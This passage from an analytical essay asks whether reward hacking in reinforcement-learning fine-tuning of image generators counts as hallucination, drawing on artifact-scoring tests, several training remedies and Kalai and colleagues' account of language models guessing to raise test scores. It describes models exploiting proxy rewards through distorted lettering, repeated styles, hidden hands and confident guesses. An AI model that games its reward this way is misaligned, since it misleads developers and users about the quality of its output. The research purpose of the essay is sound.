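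The survey's summary of this study matches each type of reward to one type of error, which the study's results don't support. Liu and colleagues say that aesthetic rewards lead to over-stylised images and consistency rewards to deformed objects, such as lettering distorted to raise a text-recognition score. But Hong and colleagues also found deformed objects with HPS, and they didn't use a text-recognition score.

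### Whether the scores notice artifacts

To find out why training left so many artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed. A scorer earned 1 point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie. Its accuracy is the average number of points it earned per pair.

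| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
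| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 0.43 and 0.57. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than guessing on this test, and MANIQA and Aesthetic Score did slightly worse. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs. When their scores differed, they scored the clean image higher about three times out of four.

When the clean and flawed images get the same score, training doesn't favor either one. HPS does score them differently, but on these pairs the differences were almost unrelated to artifacts. That can explain why HPS training didn't remove artifacts, but not why it would add them, since drawing an extra finger doesn't raise a score that doesn't depend on fingers.

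But the test can't rule out such an incentive, because fine-tuning can lead a model to produce kinds of images that were rare in the 202 pairs, and HPS might overrate some of them. The results give the most reason for concern about MANIQA and Aesthetic Score, which scored the flawed image higher in more than half of the pairs. Hong and colleagues didn't train a model on either metric alone.

### Adding a reward for clean images

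ArtifactReward, the most accurate scorer in the table, is the researchers' own. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal judge, and asks whether an image contains artifacts. The score is the judge's probability of answering "no", as a share of its probabilities for "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the judge gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

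Hong and colleagues improved the judge's instructions without retraining it, using a program that repeatedly examined the judge's mistakes, rewrote the question and kept the versions that worked best. The first version was just a question about whether anything looked unrealistic. The final one includes instructions to look for problems such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

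This took only about 200 labelled images. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept these images separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be too high.

In one pair of images, the prompt asked for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. HPS gave the flawed image a slightly higher score than the clean one (0.336 against 0.329), and Grounding DINO and ORM each gave the two images the same score. Only ArtifactReward gave the clean image a higher score (0.75 against 0.27).

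The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of their training rewards and to the existing T2I-R1 method, which already combines four rewards. The table shows the WISE scores with and without ArtifactReward.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B model | Realism, 1B model | Consistency, 7B model | Realism, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
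| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.466 → 0.495 | 0.593 → 0.645 |

Penalising artifacts improved realism in every case, by 0.10 on average for both model sizes, but improved consistency with the prompts by only about 0.01 on average. This supports keeping separate scores for defects and mismatches.

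The difference is clearest in the larger model trained on HPS. With ArtifactReward, its realism rose well above its level before any fine-tuning, but its consistency was still slightly below. The extra reward seems to have removed much of the harm that shows up as artifacts, but some other harm remained.

Aesthetic scores fell in most cases, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. They measured all of these effects with automatic judges, so a human count of the remaining defects would be useful. ArtifactReward is also a proxy, and a model could probably learn to exploit it, for example by hiding people's hands.

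### The argument in three steps

Liu and colleagues don't spell out why reward hacking would be a form of hallucination. They add only that the model generates plausible content that conflicts with the prompt. The argument that best fits their description has three steps:

1. Images from a model that has hacked its reward contain content that neither the prompt nor reality supports.
2. Content that neither the prompt nor reality supports is a hallucination.
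3. Reward hacking is therefore a kind of hallucination.

Step 1 is true of many images. Tan and colleagues suggest that models learn to raise their reward by adding irrelevant details, and they call this a shortcut. An unrequested crowd in a machine shop would be an example, and so would the person merged with a bear if the reward had encouraged it.

But reward hacking can also do damage without producing any such content. Liu and colleagues list monotonous style among its symptoms, alongside artifacts and oversaturated colours. Suppose a model draws a different beach each time before fine-tuning, and afterwards always draws the same golden sunset because the reward model scores sunsets highly. Every picture shows the boy and the dog and could be a real photograph, so the fault is visible only to someone who looks at many of them. If the developer wanted variety, this is reward hacking, even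 though no single image contains a hallucination.

Researchers treat this loss of variety as a problem in its own right. DiverseGRPO, one of the methods in the survey, sorts the images made for one prompt into clusters and adds a bonus to the reward of each image:

$$r_i^{\text{diverse}} = r_i + \frac{\lambda}{|C_i|}$$

Here *r_i* is the ordinary reward for image *i*, *|C_i|* is the number of images in its cluster, and *λ* sets the size of the bonus. If ten of twelve beach images show sunsets and two show rain, and *λ* is 1, each sunset image gets a bonus of 0.1 and each rain image gets 0.5. DiverseGRPO increased a standard measure of variety by 13% to 18% without a loss of quality. The bonus doesn't depend on whether any image contains an error.

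The bare scenes that Grounding DINO encourages are another counterexample. If a user asks for a cow in a farmyard and gets a perfectly drawn cow on almost empty ground, the picture may be disappointing, but it contains nothing false. Saturated colour is a borderline case, because an impossibly orange sky could count as an artifact, but one that is only more vivid than the user wanted is a matter of taste.

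Someone defending the claim could cite Kasaei and Rohban's example of a model that makes every wedding cake white. If a hallucination can be a tendency across many images, the repeated sunsets might qualify. But this defense requires the broadest of the definitions, and it still doesn't cover the cow, because an empty background adds very little that the user didn't request.

Step 2 also depends on the definition of hallucination. "Supports" could mean that the prompt or reality requires the content, or only that neither rules it out. Every unrequested cloud is a hallucination under the first reading, while an extra rider on a horse isn't one under the second. Definitions that require hallucinations to look plausible would also exclude the most obviously over-sharpened images.

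Hallucination without reward hacking is easy to find. Aithal and colleagues' diffusion models drew repeated shapes and extra fingers, though they were never trained on a reward. These examples show that reward hacking and hallucination aren't the same thing, but reward hacking could still be one kind of hallucination among others. Only cases of reward hacking without hallucination, like the sunsets, can refute that claim.

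### A fault in an image and a fault in training

Even if every hacked image contained a hallucination, it wouldn't follow that reward hacking is a kind of hallucination. Reward hacking could cause hallucinations without being one itself.

The terms "hallucination" and "reward hacking" apply to different things. A hallucination is a fault in a model's output, and someone can look for it by comparing an image with a prompt, a fact or a collection of real photographs. Reward hacking is a relation between a training process, a proxy score and a goal, so detecting it requires knowing what the score was, whether training raised it, and whether training brought the model closer to the goal.

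Suppose an untuned model draws a woman with six fingers because of unlucky initial noise, and a model that has hacked its reward produces the same picture, pixel for pixel. Either both pictures contain a hallucination or neither does. But only the second could be a result of reward hacking, and a viewer couldn't tell this from the picture.

Some definitions of hallucination also refer to something outside the picture, such as the distribution of real data, but no definition used for images requires a reward or a goal that training has harmed. Reward hacking can produce hallucinations, but it is not a kind of hallucination. The resulting errors could reasonably be called "reward-induced hallucinations", a term that would exclude the sunsets and the lonely cow.

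### What the description gets right

The survey's phrase captures an overlap, since over-sharpening, irrelevant objects and deformed bodies appear on lists of both hallucinations and reward-hacking symptoms. Developers can also look for both with the same tools. ArtifactReward performs nearly the same check as a judge that screens images from an untuned model, and neither check requires knowing how the defect arose.

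The most interesting evidence comes from remedies that leave the reward alone. If reward hacking were purely a fault in the score, the obvious cure would be a better score. ConsistentRFT instead changed the noise and added a consistency penalty, and its images improved with the same HPS reward. Other methods in the survey also work this way:

- CPS, or coefficients-preserving sampling, changes how training adds step noise. Too much of this noise leaves visible grain in the images, which a reward model may mistake for fine texture.
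- GRPO-Guard repairs GRPO's limit on how far training can move the probability of a step, which is a set range around 1 for the ratio of the new probability to the old. In practice, the ratios drift below 1, so the limit fails to stop some of the changes it should. GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average to centre them again.

For example, suppose the permitted range is 0.9 to 1.1 and the average ratio has drifted to 0.92. A ratio of 1.05 is within the range, so training keeps increasing it. Dividing it by 0.92 gives 1.14, which is above the limit, so training stops increasing it.

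These results suggest that a flawed score does more damage when the generator or the training procedure also has weaknesses. They don't show that reward hacking and hallucination are the same, because a gentler training method could reduce hacking by keeping the model away from images that the score overrates, without fixing the score.

More fundamentally, mode interpolation and reward hacking both involve a network giving unreliable outputs for unfamiliar images. In mode interpolation, a generator produces images in gaps where it had no real data to learn from. A reward model has gaps too, and its scores there can be far too high. GARDO, another method in the survey, assumes that reward hacking often occurs where the reward model is most uncertain, so it penalizes images with uncertain scores. But in reward hacking the unreliable output is a score, and it can be unreliable even for a perfectly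 realistic picture.

### Reward hacking as one cause among several

The first version of ConsistentRFT describes reward hacking as probably one of the main causes of hallucination. This view avoids most of the problems above because it allows for hallucinations that come from pretraining and for hacking that produces no hallucinations.

The later version of the paper also helps to explain how a bad score could change the generator. Tan and colleagues rewrite the training update at the start of a round as

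$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{\Delta t}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A\left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\xi_t\right]$$

Here *ξ_t* is the random noise added at a step, *A* is the finished image's advantage, and *∂μ_θ/∂θ* describes how the model's prediction changes when its weights change. The constants *η* and *Δt* are the noise strength and the step length.

The important part of the equation is the product of *A* and *ξ_t*, which averages to zero unless the noise affects the score. If noise that makes hair sharper tends to raise the score, training makes sharp hair more likely. The equation is the same whether people like sharper hair or the reward model merely overrates it. If the reward model overrates it, repeated updates can push the image model toward harsh edges that viewers recognise as artifacts.

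This is a plausible way for a faulty score to cause a visible defect, and the equation follows from how training works. But the equation doesn't show how many defects arise this way. A large change to the weights could also damage parts of an image that don't affect the score.

A deformed hand in a fine-tuned model's image has at least three possible explanations. The original model may already have drawn such hands, and the reward did not correct this. Training may have damaged the model's ability to draw hands while improving something else. Or the reward model may have given deformed hands higher scores. The deformity itself earns reward only in the last case, although all three can contribute to a fall in the true objective. For HPS, Hong and colleagues' pair test points most strongly to the first or second explanation, because HPS scores barely depended on which image was flawed.

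### Guessing in language models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests reward language models for guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is only 10% sure of its answer therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from saying "I don't know".

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those, it scores 60% and makes no false statements. If it guesses, it scores about 70% but makes about 300 false statements. If the goal is to help a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, guessing lowers the model's net value from 600 to 400 even though it raises the score. This fits the strict definition of reward hacking if training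 encourages the guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. At 50% confidence, answering would lose 1 point on average, and at 90% it would gain 0.6.

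In their account, the scoring rule is one reason hallucinations persist, while a separate statistical explanation covers how they first arise in pretraining. The false answer is the hallucination, and the rule helps explain why the model gives it. This closely matches the causal view of image models.

The comparison has limits because a language model can decline to answer, but an image model has to fill every part of the picture. The nearest equivalent may be to hide a difficult detail, for example by placing hands in pockets. Some generators in Wang and colleagues' tests already hid hands. Penalising every visible defect could therefore encourage models to hide difficult details, unless the score also depends on whether the requested content is there.

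### What a developer would try

A developer who thinks of reward hacking as hallucination will probably look for faulty images first. They might filter the output, use a different sampler, add a consistency penalty or train on more pictures of hands. These are sensible responses to deformed hands, but filtering out defects wouldn't restore the variety lost to a preference for sunsets.

Someone who thinks of the problem as reward hacking will start with the score. They might combine several rewards, penalise large changes to the model, or stop training when people's ratings begin to fall. Combining rewards doesn't help much if all of them fail to detect the same defect. Hong and colleagues still found artifacts when they used HPS and Grounding DINO together.

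DDRL, an approach tested with more than a million hours of GPU time and 10,000 human evaluations, addresses both problems. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$$

The second term grows when the model *π_θ* gives low probability to images that are common in real data, *p_data*. The weight *α* sets the term's strength. The term discourages the model from ceasing to generate rainy beaches, even if the reward model scores sunsets higher. It also brings real images back into a stage of training that normally has none, which may help preserve normal hands.

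### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The disagreement over whether reward hacking is a kind of hallucination is partly about definitions, so experiments cannot settle it completely. They could, however, show how much of the hallucination in fine-tuned models comes from the reward.

The simplest test would involve no training. Researchers could generate 100 images for each prompt with the original model, keep the one with the highest reward, and have people count its defects. They could then do the same with groups of 10 and with single images. If defects became more common as the group got larger, the score itself would be favouring them. If they didn't, but fine-tuning on the same score still increased them, damage from training would be the more likely explanation. The results would need to be interpreted with some caution, because fine-tuning can lead to images that the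 original model would almost never produce.

A second experiment would generate images from the same prompt and initial noise before and after fine-tuning, using a sampler that adds no further noise. People could then mark which defects disappeared, stayed or were new. Those that stayed would probably come from pretraining, and only the new ones would be candidates for reward-induced hallucination. Most studies compare averages, which can miss this distinction. For example, if fine-tuning removes 50 deformed hands and creates 50 others, the total doesn't change.

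The best way to test whether the reward causes new defects would be to replace it with careful human ratings while keeping the training method and the size of the change to the model as similar as possible. If some of the defects disappeared, the old reward would be their cause. Any that remained would point to the training method, and calling them reward hacking would lead developers to fix the reward instead.
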